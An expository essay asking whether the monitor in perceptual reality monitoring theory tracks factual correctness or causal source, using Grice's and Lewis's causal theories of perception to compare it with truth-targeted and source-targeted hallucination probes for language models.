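# Whether a reality monitor tracks factual correctness or causal provenance

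## Reality monitors and hallucination detectors

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposed perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), a theory of consciousness that the philosopher Matthias Michel has helped to develop. Its central claim is that a perceptual state, such as the sight of a red dot, is conscious when a mechanism in the brain marks it as a reliable sign of how the world is now. This mechanism, called a reality monitor, sorts a system's own representations into those that come from the world and those that do not.

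Hallucination detectors come from a different field. Engineers build them to catch when language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, produce fluent text that is false or unsupported by the input. Like a reality monitor, a hallucination detector checks a system's states or outputs before anything else relies on them, and people who study whether AI systems could be conscious have a specific reason to compare the two. The comparison is difficult because most hallucination detectors learn from labels that mark statements as true or false, while a reality monitor seems to sort representations by where they came from.

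PRM is a higher-order theory of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* traces these theories to the observation that most kinds of mental state seem to have both conscious and unconscious versions. A driver lost in a daydream may "come to" with no awareness of the last few miles, but must have been seeing the road. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, deny seeing anything in the affected part of their visual field but guess with remarkable accuracy what is there. Higher-order theorists explain the difference by saying that a conscious state is one the subject is in some way aware of being in. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, by Brown, Lau and LeDoux, describes this awareness using two levels of representation. A first-order representation is about the world, for instance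 about a red dot. A higher-order representation is about another mental representation, and might represent that one is seeing a red dot.

### Why a brain would need a monitor

The argument for PRM begins with the fact that neurons representing a feature of the world also fire when that feature is absent, as Michel points out in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Random noise can drive face-selective neurons to fire as fast as a real face does. When someone holds five objects and their locations in memory for ten seconds with nothing on the screen, researchers can still decode the objects from activity in visual areas. Expectation can also activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus arrives.

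If the brain turned all of these signals into beliefs, it would believe in faces that were not there and in objects that had long since left the screen. It can't sort the signals by what they represent, because a face signal represents a face whether a face or noise caused it. Michel concludes that cognitive systems need some gateway between perception and belief, which he calls the discriminator, so that similar signals can have different consequences. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning design in which one network generates artificial data and a second, the discriminator, learns to separate them from real data. In the analogy, the sensory systems are the generators and the reality monitor is the discriminator.

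The phrase "reality monitoring" is older than the theory and comes from research on memory. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used it for the process by which people work out whether they perceived or imagined a remembered event. Someone halfway to work, for example, may wonder whether they remember locking the front door or only thinking about locking it. On Johnson and Raye's account, people usually infer the answer from the characteristics of the memory. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to retain more traces of the mental work that produced them. The judgement concerns the memory's origin, so someone who correctly decides that they only imagined locking the door still doesn't know whether it is locked.

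PRM applies this kind of sorting to present perception instead of memory and treats it as automatic. It also uses the sorting to explain why some perceptual states are conscious, which Johnson and Raye did not do.

### From signal to belief

Suppose a red dot appears on a screen. Neurons in the visual system fire and so represent a red dot. This is the first-order representation, and so far nothing makes it conscious.

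Some signals do not reach the discriminator because they are too weak or too brief, and others have no route to it. For example, it receives no direct input from retinal ganglion cells, which carry information out of the eye. The signals that do reach it have either external or internal causes, and the internal causes include noise and top-down activity such as imagery and expectation. In Michel's account, the discriminator's main function is to stop internally generated signals from affecting thought and behaviour in the way that externally caused signals should.

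The discriminator cannot detect a signal's causes directly, so it has to combine cues. Michel thinks the most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far the current activity departs from the usual level of noise. Another cue is control, since a signal that changes with a person's intentions is more likely to be self-generated. But control is fallible, because people also change what they see by moving their eyes. Predictability may also help, because signals that arise internally and involuntarily tend to be less predictable than signals from outside.

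The discriminator then produces a pointer and a tag. In computing, a pointer is a symbol that refers to the address where a piece of information is stored. If today's date is stored at address 100, a program can find it by following a pointer to 100, which does not itself contain the date. Michel supposes that the discriminator refers to the red-dot signal in the same way, so the brain does not have to represent the red dot twice. The tag indicates how reliably the signal at that address represents the present world. If the address is 101, a favourable output might be worded as "101 reflects the world as it is right now", while an unfavourable one would mark the signal at 101 as internally generated. The favourable wording describes the signal's fit with the world, whereas the unfavourable one describes its origin, and PRM's defenders do not always word the tag the same way.

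PRM requires only a modest kind of higher-order representation. Brown and colleagues list it as a theory that doesn't require complex thoughts, conceptual processing or explicit metacognition (deliberate judgement about one's own mental processes). The higher-order states it needs are "mere indexes" to first-order ones.

In the last step, when the belief-forming system receives a pointer with a favourable tag, it follows the pointer to the signal, and the person acquires a strong disposition to believe that a red dot is there. This disposition persists even if someone trustworthy has told the person that there is no dot.

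According to Michel, a person consciously represents a feature when the discriminator monitors the relevant first-order state and sends the belief system a pointer to it. If the discriminator sends no pointer, the person represents the feature unconsciously. He illustrates this with a malfunction in which the red-dot signal is intact but never activates the discriminator. The person is then unaware of seeing the dot and is not inclined to believe it is there. Michel maintains that this person does not consciously see the dot in any sense.

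Taken literally, this rule does not settle every case. A signal tagged "internally generated" also has a pointer, yet in the theory the monitor is meant to keep such signals from passing as perceptions. Mental imagery makes the problem harder, because picturing a friend's face is a conscious experience with an internal cause. The rule is clear enough for ordinary perception, where the conscious states are those that the monitor passes on as signs of the present world.

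The rule could also explain some puzzling findings. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex reduces all sensory activity, including noise. A discriminator still calibrated to the old level of noise would reject the remaining visual signals as too weak to be reliable, even though they carry enough information for a good guess. The opposite error should occur when noise rises and the discriminator fails to adjust. Michel cites an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues in which added noise in the visual cortex made people less accurate in a visual task but more confident. These explanations fit the data, though they were partly built to do so. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the evidence for higher-order theories is compatible with global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information being shared widely across the brain.

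The design does not require neurons. Following Lau, Michel imagines a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general system for forming beliefs. If the discriminator wrongly passes on noise in the red sensor, the robot might report that it knows there is nothing red in front of it but still has the urge to believe there is. Michel suggests that if the discriminator also tracks which colours it can tell apart, such a robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like.

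### Detectors for language models

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Its answers can draw on parametric knowledge, which training stores in the model's weights (the numerical settings of the network), and on contextual knowledge, which comes from the current input, such as a document the user has pasted in.

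Researchers borrowed the word "hallucination" from psychology, where it describes a perception-like experience without a corresponding stimulus. The psychological term therefore concerns what caused an experience. Language model researchers use the word more loosely, some for false statements and others for statements that the supplied input does not support.

One common way to detect hallucinations is with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A simple probe takes one such list, *h*, and computes

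*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and applies the function σ to turn the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researcher supplies many lists of activations, each with a label, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change. If the researcher labels the same activations differently, training produces a different detector.

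A truth-targeted detector, or factuality classifier, is one trained or scored on labels for factual correctness. For example, a researcher might ask a model several thousand trivia questions and mark the answers against a key. For a question about the capital of Australia, the researcher would label "Canberra" true and "Sydney" false, regardless of how the model arrived at either answer.

Researchers train or score a source-targeted detector on labels for where an output came from. For example, a researcher might ask a model when a certain museum opened, and the model answers 1921 from its weights. The researcher then supplies a passage that gives the year as 1911 and asks again. The researcher labels an answer of 1911 "from the passage" and an answer of 1921 "from the weights". The researcher doesn't need to know when the museum opened to assign these labels.

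Researchers often report a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a detector of false answers scores three false answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It correctly ranks the false answer higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC describes performance on a particular set of labels, so a high AUROC for detecting false answers doesn't show how well the same scores would detect answers that came from the weights.

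### The indicator HOT-2

The comparison between such detectors and PRM's monitor stems from a list of fourteen "indicator properties" in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023). They proposed to assess AI systems by looking for functions that scientific theories connect with consciousness. They regard behavioural tests as unreliable, because developers can train a system to imitate human behaviour while it works very differently inside. Their working hypothesis is that the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They derived the properties, each of which at least one theory treats as necessary, from a survey of theories, and they argue that a system with more of them is more likely to be conscious. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate.

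Four of the indicators come from computational higher-order theories, and they follow the outline of PRM closely. HOT-1 is the presence of generative, top-down or noisy perception modules, which create the need for a monitor. HOT-2 is the monitor itself, described as "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". HOT-3 corresponds to the last step of the architecture, a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with the monitor's output. HOT-4 concerns how experiences resemble and differ from one another, which PRM alone does not explain.

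The later journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), still uses theory-derived indicators to inform estimates of whether a particular system is conscious. Its abstract extends the method to future theories and, unlike the 2023 abstract, gives no conclusion about current systems.

Of the indicators, a hallucination detector most resembles HOT-2. A probe grades a model's internal states, and a low grade can be a reason to distrust what the model is about to write. The detector does not resemble HOT-3, since engineers usually attach a probe from outside and the model's own processing never receives the score. HOT-2's wording also leaves unclear what the monitor has to pick out. "Noise" refers to a kind of cause, whereas people ordinarily call a source of information "reliable" when it tends to be right. A detector that scores the truth of a model's answers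 could be extremely accurate, but if PRM's monitor sorts representations by their source, it is unclear whether such a detector is the right kind of monitor.

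## Truth and causal source as separate properties

Truth and causal source usually go together, though each can occur without the other. When someone seems to see a cup on the table, there is generally a cup there, and the cup both causes the experience and makes it accurate. A truth detector and a source monitor can therefore produce the same results most of the time.

Factual correctness, or truth, is a relation between a representation's content and how things are. This is straightforward for statements but needs more explanation for visual experiences. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, the philosopher David Lewis (1980) treats the content of an experience as, roughly, the belief it tends to produce. Because people bring different background beliefs to the same sight, he counts only the beliefs that the experience would produce in almost everyone. An experience "matches"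 the scene to the extent that its content is correct. This definition leaves open what caused the experience.

Causal provenance, or source, is a relation between a representation and whatever produced it. Light from a cup can produce the experience of a cup, and so can a drug or a memory. Whether an experience has the right source depends on which source is designated as the right one. In one of Lewis's examples, a man hallucinates under the influence of visual memory and seems to see a scene from long ago. The past scene caused his experience and matches it, but he does not see that scene, because it is not before his eyes. For perception, then, the designated source is the scene before the eyes now.

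### Four kinds of experience

Philosophers usually sort perceptual experiences into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) illustrates them with an experience as of a red object. The person may be seeing a red object and its colour (veridical perception), seeing a green object (illusion), or not seeing an object at all (hallucination). This list does not separate the case in which a person hallucinates a red object while a red object happens to be there. Classifying experiences by both truth and causal source puts that case in its own category.

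| | The experience is accurate | The experience is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **The scene produces it** | Ordinary seeing | Illusion |
| **Something else produces it** | Accurate hallucination | Inaccurate hallucination |

Illusion and accurate hallucination are the discordant cases, in which truth and source give opposite verdicts.

Real experiences do not always fit one cell. Dolcini notes in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* that patients who sometimes see things that are not there may at other times see real things incorrectly, and that features of the visual environment can trigger hallucinations. When people see faces in curtains, the curtain contributes to the experience, but the face comes largely from the viewer's own visual system. It may be best to ask about the source of each feature separately, and to accept that the answer can be a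 matter of degree.

### Grice's clock

The best-known argument that seeing requires a particular cause is in Grice's *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961). Grice supposes that it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf, and asks what else must be true for that person to see a clock. An obvious answer is that there must be a clock on the shelf, in the person's field of view.

Grice argues that an accurate experience is not enough for seeing an object. Suppose an expert stimulates a person's cortex so that it looks to the person as if there is a clock on a shelf. A clock is in fact there, but the person's impression would stay the same if someone moved the clock or took it away. Grice thinks we would be inclined to say that the person does not see the clock, even though the impression is accurate, because the clock plays no part in producing it.

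Grice's second example uses only ordinary objects. A man seems to see a pillar at a certain distance, and there is a pillar exactly there, but a mirror in front of it reflects a different, similar pillar. According to Grice, the man sees the reflected pillar and not the one behind the mirror, because only the reflected pillar affects how things look to him.

Non-philosophers agree with only part of this. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* (Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, 2016) presented similar cases to 68 people without formal training in philosophy, most of them students. Participants rated their agreement that they would "see" the object from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). An ordinary view of a tomato averaged 9.4, the pillar behind the mirror 2.1, and the clock 4.4. Opinion on the clock was sharply divided, with a quarter of participants choosing 1 and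 15% choosing 10. Roberts and colleagues conclude that ordinary intuitions strongly support, at most, a rule that nothing may block the line of sight. They regard this as a problem for the claim that causation is part of the concept of perception.

The sample was small, and the researchers had excluded another 65 people for failing comprehension questions. But even a firmer result would only be about the word "see". Someone who insists that the person sees the clock can still agree that the experience is accurate and that the expert's apparatus, not the clock, is producing it, which is all the table assumes.

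Grice also recognised that a causal link is not sufficient for seeing an object. When people look at their hands, the sun and their own eyes help to cause the experience, but they see neither. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that the perceived object is the one whose alteration would change only some of a person's visual impressions, whereas a change in the sun or the eyes would affect all of them. Grice replied with an example of several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own concealed torch. Changing one torch would alter only some of the person's impressions, but the person does not see the torch.

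He concludes that the object must contribute in the same kind of way as a hand does when someone looks at it in good light, and he leaves it to specialists to say what that way is. This seems reasonable for an account of an everyday concept, but it does not explain why some causal routes are suitable and others are not, which anyone building or identifying a source monitor would need to know.

### Deviant causal chains

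In a deviant causal chain, the right cause produces the right effect in the wrong way. Lewis gives several examples in which the scene before someone's eyes causes a matching experience, but the person still does not see the scene.

In the simplest example, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that always produce the same experience when switched on, that of one particular sort of landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance he is facing a bright landscape of that sort, so the landscape causes an accurate experience of a landscape. But a bright car park would have given him the same experience. In another example, a wizard casts a spell that makes an onlooker hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to be of a wizard casting a spell.

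Lewis rejects the requirement that sight use the normal process, in which light forms an image on the retina and signals travel up the optic nerve. That requirement would rule these cases out, but it would also rule out a prosthetic eye made from a camera, a computer and electrodes, which could restore a blind person's sight. How often the process gets things right doesn't determine whether someone sees, either. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, and its owner would still see on that occasion. A series of lucky hallucinations would not be sight even if it improbably went on for years.

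### Dependence across alternative scenes

Lewis's solution is to ask what would have happened if the scene had been different. In genuine seeing, a different scene would have produced a correspondingly different experience. In the light meter and wizard cases it would not have, and the match is "a lucky accident".

His condition can be written out precisely. Let *E*(*s*) be the experience that a scene *s* would cause. There must be a large class of possible scenes, divided into many non-overlapping subclasses that together cover it, such that:

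1. for every scene *s* in the large class, *E*(*s*) closely matches *s*; and
2. if *s* and *t* are in different subclasses, then *E*(*s*) and *E*(*t*) are different.

The light meter fails the first requirement, since a bright car park would cause an experience of a landscape. The second requirement deals with total darkness. Lewis regards seeing as a capacity to discriminate, but every pitch-dark scene causes the same experience. That experience is correct, though limited, and the person cannot use it to tell one dark scene from another.

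The condition can be met imperfectly. Lewis imagines someone who cannot bear the sight of Martians and has been hypnotised to see a black cat whenever a Martian is present. This person sees perfectly well when there are no Martians. The condition also comes in degrees, because the class of scenes can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or less numerous, and the match more or less close. Lewis expects borderline cases, such as partial blindness and crude prosthetic vision.

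The dependence also has to be causal. Suppose a man hallucinates at random, and a fast computer reads his brain states, predicts each hallucination and lights up a screen in front of him to match. His experiences correspond perfectly to the screen over time, but the screen does not cause them, since his earlier brain states cause both. Even a perfect correlation between a representation and the scene is therefore weaker evidence of source than it first appears.

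### The censor

The most serious objection to Lewis's remedy concerns a case he discussed himself. A man's eyes work normally, and the scene before him causes a matching experience in the usual way. A censor stands by to make sure that he has exactly this experience. The censor does nothing because the scene already produces it, but if the scene had been different, the censor would have intervened and the experience would have been the same.

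The man's experience thus does not depend on the scene, and Lewis concludes that he is having an accurate hallucination. Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, considers this plainly wrong and reports that most people he consulted agree. The man's visual system is doing everything a visual system does when someone sees, and a bystander who never acts should not make him blind.

Le Catt responds by looking at the steps of the process. The scene causes some intermediate state, perhaps a pattern of activity in the optic nerve, and that state causes the experience. If the scene had been different, the intermediate state would have been different too. If only the intermediate state had been different, the censor would already have found the scene satisfactory and remained idle, so a different experience would have followed. The experience therefore depends on the intermediate state, which depends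 on the scene, even though the experience does not depend on the scene overall. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and proposes that it is enough for seeing.

Lewis wrote this objection to his own work under the name of his cat, Bruce Le Catt, as Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* recounts.

The reply acknowledges that neither intuition nor the revised condition clearly settles the case if the censor is part of the mechanism that produces the experience. The repair leaves most of Lewis's account in place. The light meter and the wizard provide neither kind of dependence, so both remain cases of hallucination.

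### The two parts of provenance

Provenance therefore requires both that the source be among the causes of the representation and that the representation depend on the source, overall or step by step, in a way that preserves information about it. The wizard's spell meets only the first condition. The computer-controlled screen produces a representation that corresponds to the source but is not caused by it.

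The light meter distinguishes only scenes above its threshold from scenes below it, so it can convey at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A visual system that reliably told apart 1,024 equally likely scenes would convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. By requiring many subclasses, Lewis in effect requires many more than two distinguishable outcomes.

Lewis's first requirement goes beyond provenance. The experience must match the scene across the whole class, which includes a good deal of truth. That is appropriate for an account of seeing, but using it to define "source" would blur the table's distinction between source and truth. Someone wearing goggles that swap red and green has an inaccurate experience of every tomato and every lettuce, yet the two still look different, and anyone who knew about the goggles could work out the real colours. The experience is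 an illusion, but its source is intact because the information about colour has survived. Lewis leaves open whether a person whose experience is systematically wrong in this way could count as seeing, and claims only that his conditions are sufficient.

### The same table for language models

The table applies to a language model once someone has designated a source. Suppose the source is the museum passage that gives the opening year as 1911 and the number of floors as three. Suppose also that the museum opened in 1921 and does have three floors.

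| | The output is true | The output is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage produces it** | "It has three floors" | "It opened in 1911" |
| **Something else produces it** | "It opened in 1921" | "It opened in 1934" |

The answer "1911" is false but faithful to the passage, whereas "1921" is true but has no source in the passage. If the model had learned the year from a good encyclopedia during training, "1921" would have a respectable source in the model's parametric knowledge, and whether the answer was sourced would depend on whether parametric knowledge counts. If the model had guessed, "1921" would be a confabulation by any standard, even though it is correct.

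Researchers define "truth" in different ways, as they do "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) observes that work on summarisation usually defines truth by the source document, while work on open-domain question answering is usually concerned with real-world facts. By the first convention, a summary that gives the year as 1911 is "true" if the source does, even when the year is wrong. Here, "truth" means agreement with the world.

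Several papers nonetheless recognise cases where truth and source don't match. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, repeats a definition of "factual hallucination" as content that is correct about the world but can't be inferred directly from the source. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats hallucinations as unwarranted statements, not simply untrue ones, so a hallucination may be true by accident and a false statement may not be a hallucination. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, also separates support from correctness. In his example, a model has information that two countries held trade talks but none about the outcome, and it answers that they agreed to cut tariffs by 15%. If they did, he calls the answer a "lucky hallucination".

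These definitions mostly concern support, a relation between the content of an answer and the content of the evidence. Karpowicz argues that one can check support using only the answer and the evidence. Provenance also depends on what caused the answer. A model might answer "1911" because its training data contained the same mistake as the passage, and might have given that answer without the passage. The passage would then support the answer without having caused it, much as Grice's clock matches an experience it did not cause.

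Lewis's method suggests a test in which a researcher changes the year in the passage to 1934 and asks again. If the answer changes to match 1934 and any other year the researcher substitutes, it depends on the passage in the right way. If the model still answers "1911", it probably drew the year from somewhere else. The test can fail if there is something like a censor, such as a filter that would replace any other year with 1911. The researcher would then have to examine the steps between the passage and the answer.

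The two tables differ in where an error can arise. In perception, the scene is both the designated source and what makes the experience true or false, so an inaccurate experience with the right source must have gone wrong between the scene and the experience. A passage, however, is itself a representation and can be mistaken. A model that copies "1911" has reproduced the passage correctly, and its answer is false only because the passage is.

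### A worked count

A constructed example shows how much a truth detector can reveal about source. Suppose that a model produces 1,000 outputs, distributed as follows.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sourced** | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| **Unsourced** | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The numbers are hypothetical, and measured frequencies may be quite different. In this example, 93% of the sourced outputs are true, compared with 40% of the unsourced ones, which fits the ordinary expectation that sourced outputs are more often true.

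A perfect truth detector would flag all 200 false outputs and no others, while a perfect source detector would flag all 250 unsourced outputs and no others. Both would accept the 700 outputs that are sourced and true and flag the 150 that are unsourced and false, so they would agree on 850 outputs, or 85%. They would disagree on the remaining 150, which are the 50 sourced but false outputs and the 100 unsourced but true ones.

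As a detector of unsourced outputs, the truth detector catches 150 of the 250, a recall of 60%. Of the 200 outputs it flags, 150 are unsourced, a precision of 75%. Its AUROC on the source labels is about 0.77, counting ties as half. If a researcher scores the same detector on finding sourced outputs instead, recall rises to 93% and precision to 87.5%, because sourced outputs are the majority.

The detector makes no mistakes about truth, so none of these shortfalls comes from a fault in it. A score of 85% against source labels is therefore not enough on its own to tell a mediocre source detector from a perfect truth detector.

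The choice of test cases affects the scores even more. If the researcher removed the 150 discordant outputs, the truth and source labels would match on all the remaining outputs, and both detectors would score 100% against either set of labels. On the discordant outputs alone, each detector would score 0% against the other's labels.

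## What perceptual reality monitoring theory says the monitor tracks

Whether a truth detector could serve as PRM's monitor depends on what the monitor's tag means, and the theory's defenders have worded the tag in ways that support more than one answer. Michel gives two sample tags, "101 reflects the world as it is right now" and "101 is internally generated". If the first means that the signal is correct, both tags can apply to the same signal. For example, if noise produces a red-dot signal while a red dot happens to be on the screen, the signal is both internally generated and correct.

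The word "reflects" adds to the uncertainty because it can mean that one thing is produced by another, as a mirror image is produced by a face, or only that the two agree, as when a map reflects the current road layout. The favourable tag is a claim about source if Michel means the first and a claim about truth if he means the second.

### The wording of the tag

Lau's own formulations do not settle whether the monitor tracks correctness or provenance. Closer to Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes his 2019 paper, in which the higher-order representation has the content that a first-order one is "a reliable reflection of the external world right now". It also quotes his 2022 book, where the tag indicates "the suitable epistemic status of the sensory representation", which is roughly its fitness as a basis for belief. Neither phrase mentions internal generation. On the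 next page of the book, Lau writes that when a sensory representation becomes conscious we tend to think that "its content reflects the state of the world right now". This is closer to a claim of truth, but it describes what the person tends to think, and the tag could produce that tendency without having the same meaning.

The summary on the same page also mixes correctness with provenance. Closer to Truth describes the tag as marking a sensory state as "reflecting real-world truth", but describes the discriminator as separating true perceptions from memory, fantasy and neuronal noise, which differ in their source.

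In their review of Lau's book, also titled *In Consciousness We Trust*, the philosophers Phillips and Brown understand the monitor in terms of source. They say it determines roughly whether activity in sensory areas is noise or the result of sensory stimulation. They add that people must actively resist believing a representation tagged as genuine perception when they know it is false, as with a stubborn illusion. On their account, a false representation can therefore carry this tag.

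The wording is most consistent in research on the ability itself, rather than on the theory of consciousness. In *Perceptual reality monitoring*, Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) define this ability as determining whether a current sensory experience reflects perception or imagination. They classify its errors by comparing an experience's true source with the source a person attributes to it. Someone who attributes an internally generated experience to the outside world is hallucinating or dreaming. Someone can also mistake a real stimulus for imagination. The classification has no separate category for whether the content is true.

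In perceptual reality monitoring theory, imagination is any sensory experience generated "in the absence of the corresponding external signals". This definition reintroduces truth, because an experience counts as imagined only if nothing external corresponds to it. Taken strictly, it excludes picturing a cup while an identical cup is in view. Such cases matter here because the content is true whether it was imagined or perceived, and several reality monitoring experiments depend on them.

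Michel moves between factual correctness and causal provenance within a few pages. He writes that in his examples of noise, working memory and expectation, neurons represent features that are not present in the world, which describes inaccuracy. But he explains the discriminator's function in terms of whether a signal's cause is internal or external. The signals in all three examples are both inaccurate and internally generated, so they fit either description.

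### Three readings

The wording supports at least three readings of a favourable tag. Let *r* be a first-order representation and *C* its content, for instance that a red dot is now at a certain place.

1. On the source reading, the tag means that the present scene is producing *r*, in a way that makes *r* depend on what is there.
2. On the reliability reading, the tag means that signals like *r* usually indicate what they represent. If *K* is the kind of signal that *r* is, the probability of *C* given *K*, written P(*C* | *K*), is high.
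3. On the accuracy reading, the tag means that *C* is true now.

The reliability reading is incomplete without a definition of *K*, because the same signal can belong to both a reliable kind and an unreliable one. A burst of noise can count as "strong activity in face-selective neurons", which usually accompanies a face, or as "spontaneous firing", which usually does not. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Since a monitor can only sort signals by features it can detect, the natural choice for *K* is the set of signals that share those features. But then a favourable tag on a strong burst of noise could be correct, because signals with these features are usually right, even though the scene did not produce this one and no face is there.

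The readings differ over when a tag is correct. Because a monitor may apply its tag incorrectly, a single mistaken tag does not refute any of them. The discordant cases can show which tags the theory's defenders would have to count as mistakes, and how common those mistakes would be.

### Four test cases

The first case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. In the second, a red dot is on a screen but the signal from the eye fails, and noise in the visual system happens to produce exactly the activity the dot would have produced. In the third, someone expects a cup on the table in the next room, the expectation activates a representation of a cup, and the cup is there. In the fourth, someone looks at a red dot, closes their eyes and holds it in memory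 for ten seconds while the dot stays where it was.

| | Source reading | Reliability reading | Accuracy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illusion** | Favourable | Favourable if *K* is clear visual signals in general | Unfavourable |
| **Noise that matches the scene** | Unfavourable | Depends on whether *K* separates noise from other signals | Favourable |
| **Correct expectation** | Unfavourable | Favourable if such expectations are usually right | Favourable |
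| **Memory of an object still present** | Unfavourable | Favourable if such objects usually stay put | Favourable |

People see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal even after measuring them. If the tag concerns accuracy, the monitor makes an error every time someone looks at the figure. Defenders of the accuracy reading can accept this, since the monitor may have no access to the measurement. If the tag concerns the source of the experience, the monitor makes no error, because the lines on the page are producing the experience and the mistake about their length arises elsewhere in the visual system.

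Other illusions are harder for the source reading to explain. In the Kanizsa figure, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see the edges of a bright triangle where the page is blank. The discs contribute, but the visual system supplies the edges. If the monitor tags each feature separately, a perfect source monitor might reject the edges, yet people see them. If it tags the whole pattern of activity, a favourable tag seems appropriate. Phillips and Brown note that Lau leaves open whether the monitor tags single neurons, populations of neurons, particular levels of visual processing or the whole hierarchy.

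Of the four cases, matching noise best separates source from accuracy, though it is the least likely to occur. Michel's rule is that people should not believe a face is present when spontaneous noise has activated their face neurons. If a face happens to be there anyway, the rule still applies if it concerns source, but not if it concerns accuracy. When Michel states the discriminator's function, he mentions only internal and external causes and makes no exception for such coincidences.

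Correct expectations are especially useful for separating source from reliability. Suppose someone's expectations about a familiar room are right 95% of the time, while the shapes they glimpse in thick fog are what they seem to be only 70% of the time. A monitor that passed on the most reliable signals would select the expectation over the glimpse. But people see the shape in the fog and don't see the cup they correctly expect to be behind the wall. A defender of the reliability reading could reply that the monitor assesses the reliability only of signals from the senses. That gives the right result, but it requires sorting signals by source first.

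The memory case has the same structure, except that the dot did cause the representation at an earlier time, so the source reading has to include the word "now". If someone replaced the red dot with a green one while the person's eyes were closed, the memory would still be of a red dot, so it does not depend on the present scene. Some neural evidence suggests that the brain marks this difference. Michel cites work by Tanigawa and colleagues in which perceived and remembered contents had similar representations in the visual cortex but were accompanied by different oscillatory patterns in the lateral prefrontal cortex. He also cites Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo, who found that activity in that region distinguishes items people or animals perceive from items they hold in working memory. These results fit a source tag well, but they do not exclude an accuracy tag. A memory task usually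 removes the item from view, so the memory is then both an internal signal and a bad guide to what is on the screen.

### Which reading the texts support

PRM's defenders want the monitor to keep noise, expectation and memory from being mistaken for perception, which fits the source reading best. On the accuracy reading, the monitor should accept these signals whenever they happen to be correct, even though they are the theory's central examples of unwanted signals. Truth enters the theory one step later, when the belief system follows the pointer and the person comes to believe that a red dot is there. That belief is true or false, but its content comes from the first-order signal, and the tag only affects whether the person adopts it.

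There is also a practical reason to sort signals by source. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that the way imagination guides behaviour places specific constraints on how a system can tell it from reality. Planning shows why those constraints might concern source. Someone deciding when to leave the house may picture a bus at the stop when one is in fact there. If the image counted as perception on that occasion, the person would go on "seeing" the bus after it had left, because the image, unlike a perception, would not change when the bus moved.

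The reliability reading nonetheless has support in Michel's text. He states that the discriminator combines its pointer with information about "how reliably" the signal represents the world, which suggests a matter of degree. He also explains several findings as the discriminator's mistakes about noise. In peripheral vision, people report more stimuli that are not there and are overconfident about what they see. One explanation is that the discriminator underestimates how noisy the periphery is relative to the centre of the visual field. Similarly, when neurons in the visual cortex are more excitable just before a stimulus, people give higher ratings of confidence and visibility, even in experiments where their accuracy does not change. A discriminator that assumed constant excitability would produce these higher ratings.

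Source and reliability are easier to reconcile if the tag is an estimate. The monitor could output P(*S* | *q*), the probability that the present scene is producing the signal (*S*) given the cues available to the monitor (*q*). Michel's two tags would then be the ends of a single scale, with "reflects the world as it is right now" near 1 and "internally generated" near 0. This also explains why misjudging the level of noise would produce the wrong tag.

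"Reliable" could mean more than "likely to have an external source." Someone looking through fog may be certain that something outside them is producing the shape they see, but unsure whether it is a dog. The signal very probably has an external source, but it is a poor guide to what is there. The texts do not settle whether such a signal should receive a strong or a weak tag.

Two visual effects that Michel discusses are a small piece of evidence against the reliability reading. If researchers keep an image fixed on the retina, for instance with a contact lens that carries a tiny projector, the image usually fades from experience. In motion-induced blindness, a stationary yellow disc disappears when shown against a rotating grid of blue crosses. Michel suggests that the discriminator rejects the fixed image because events in the outside world don't usually follow the movements of the eyes.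 It may reject the disc because a spot that stays still while the whole background moves resembles a scotoma, a blind spot usually caused by retinal damage.

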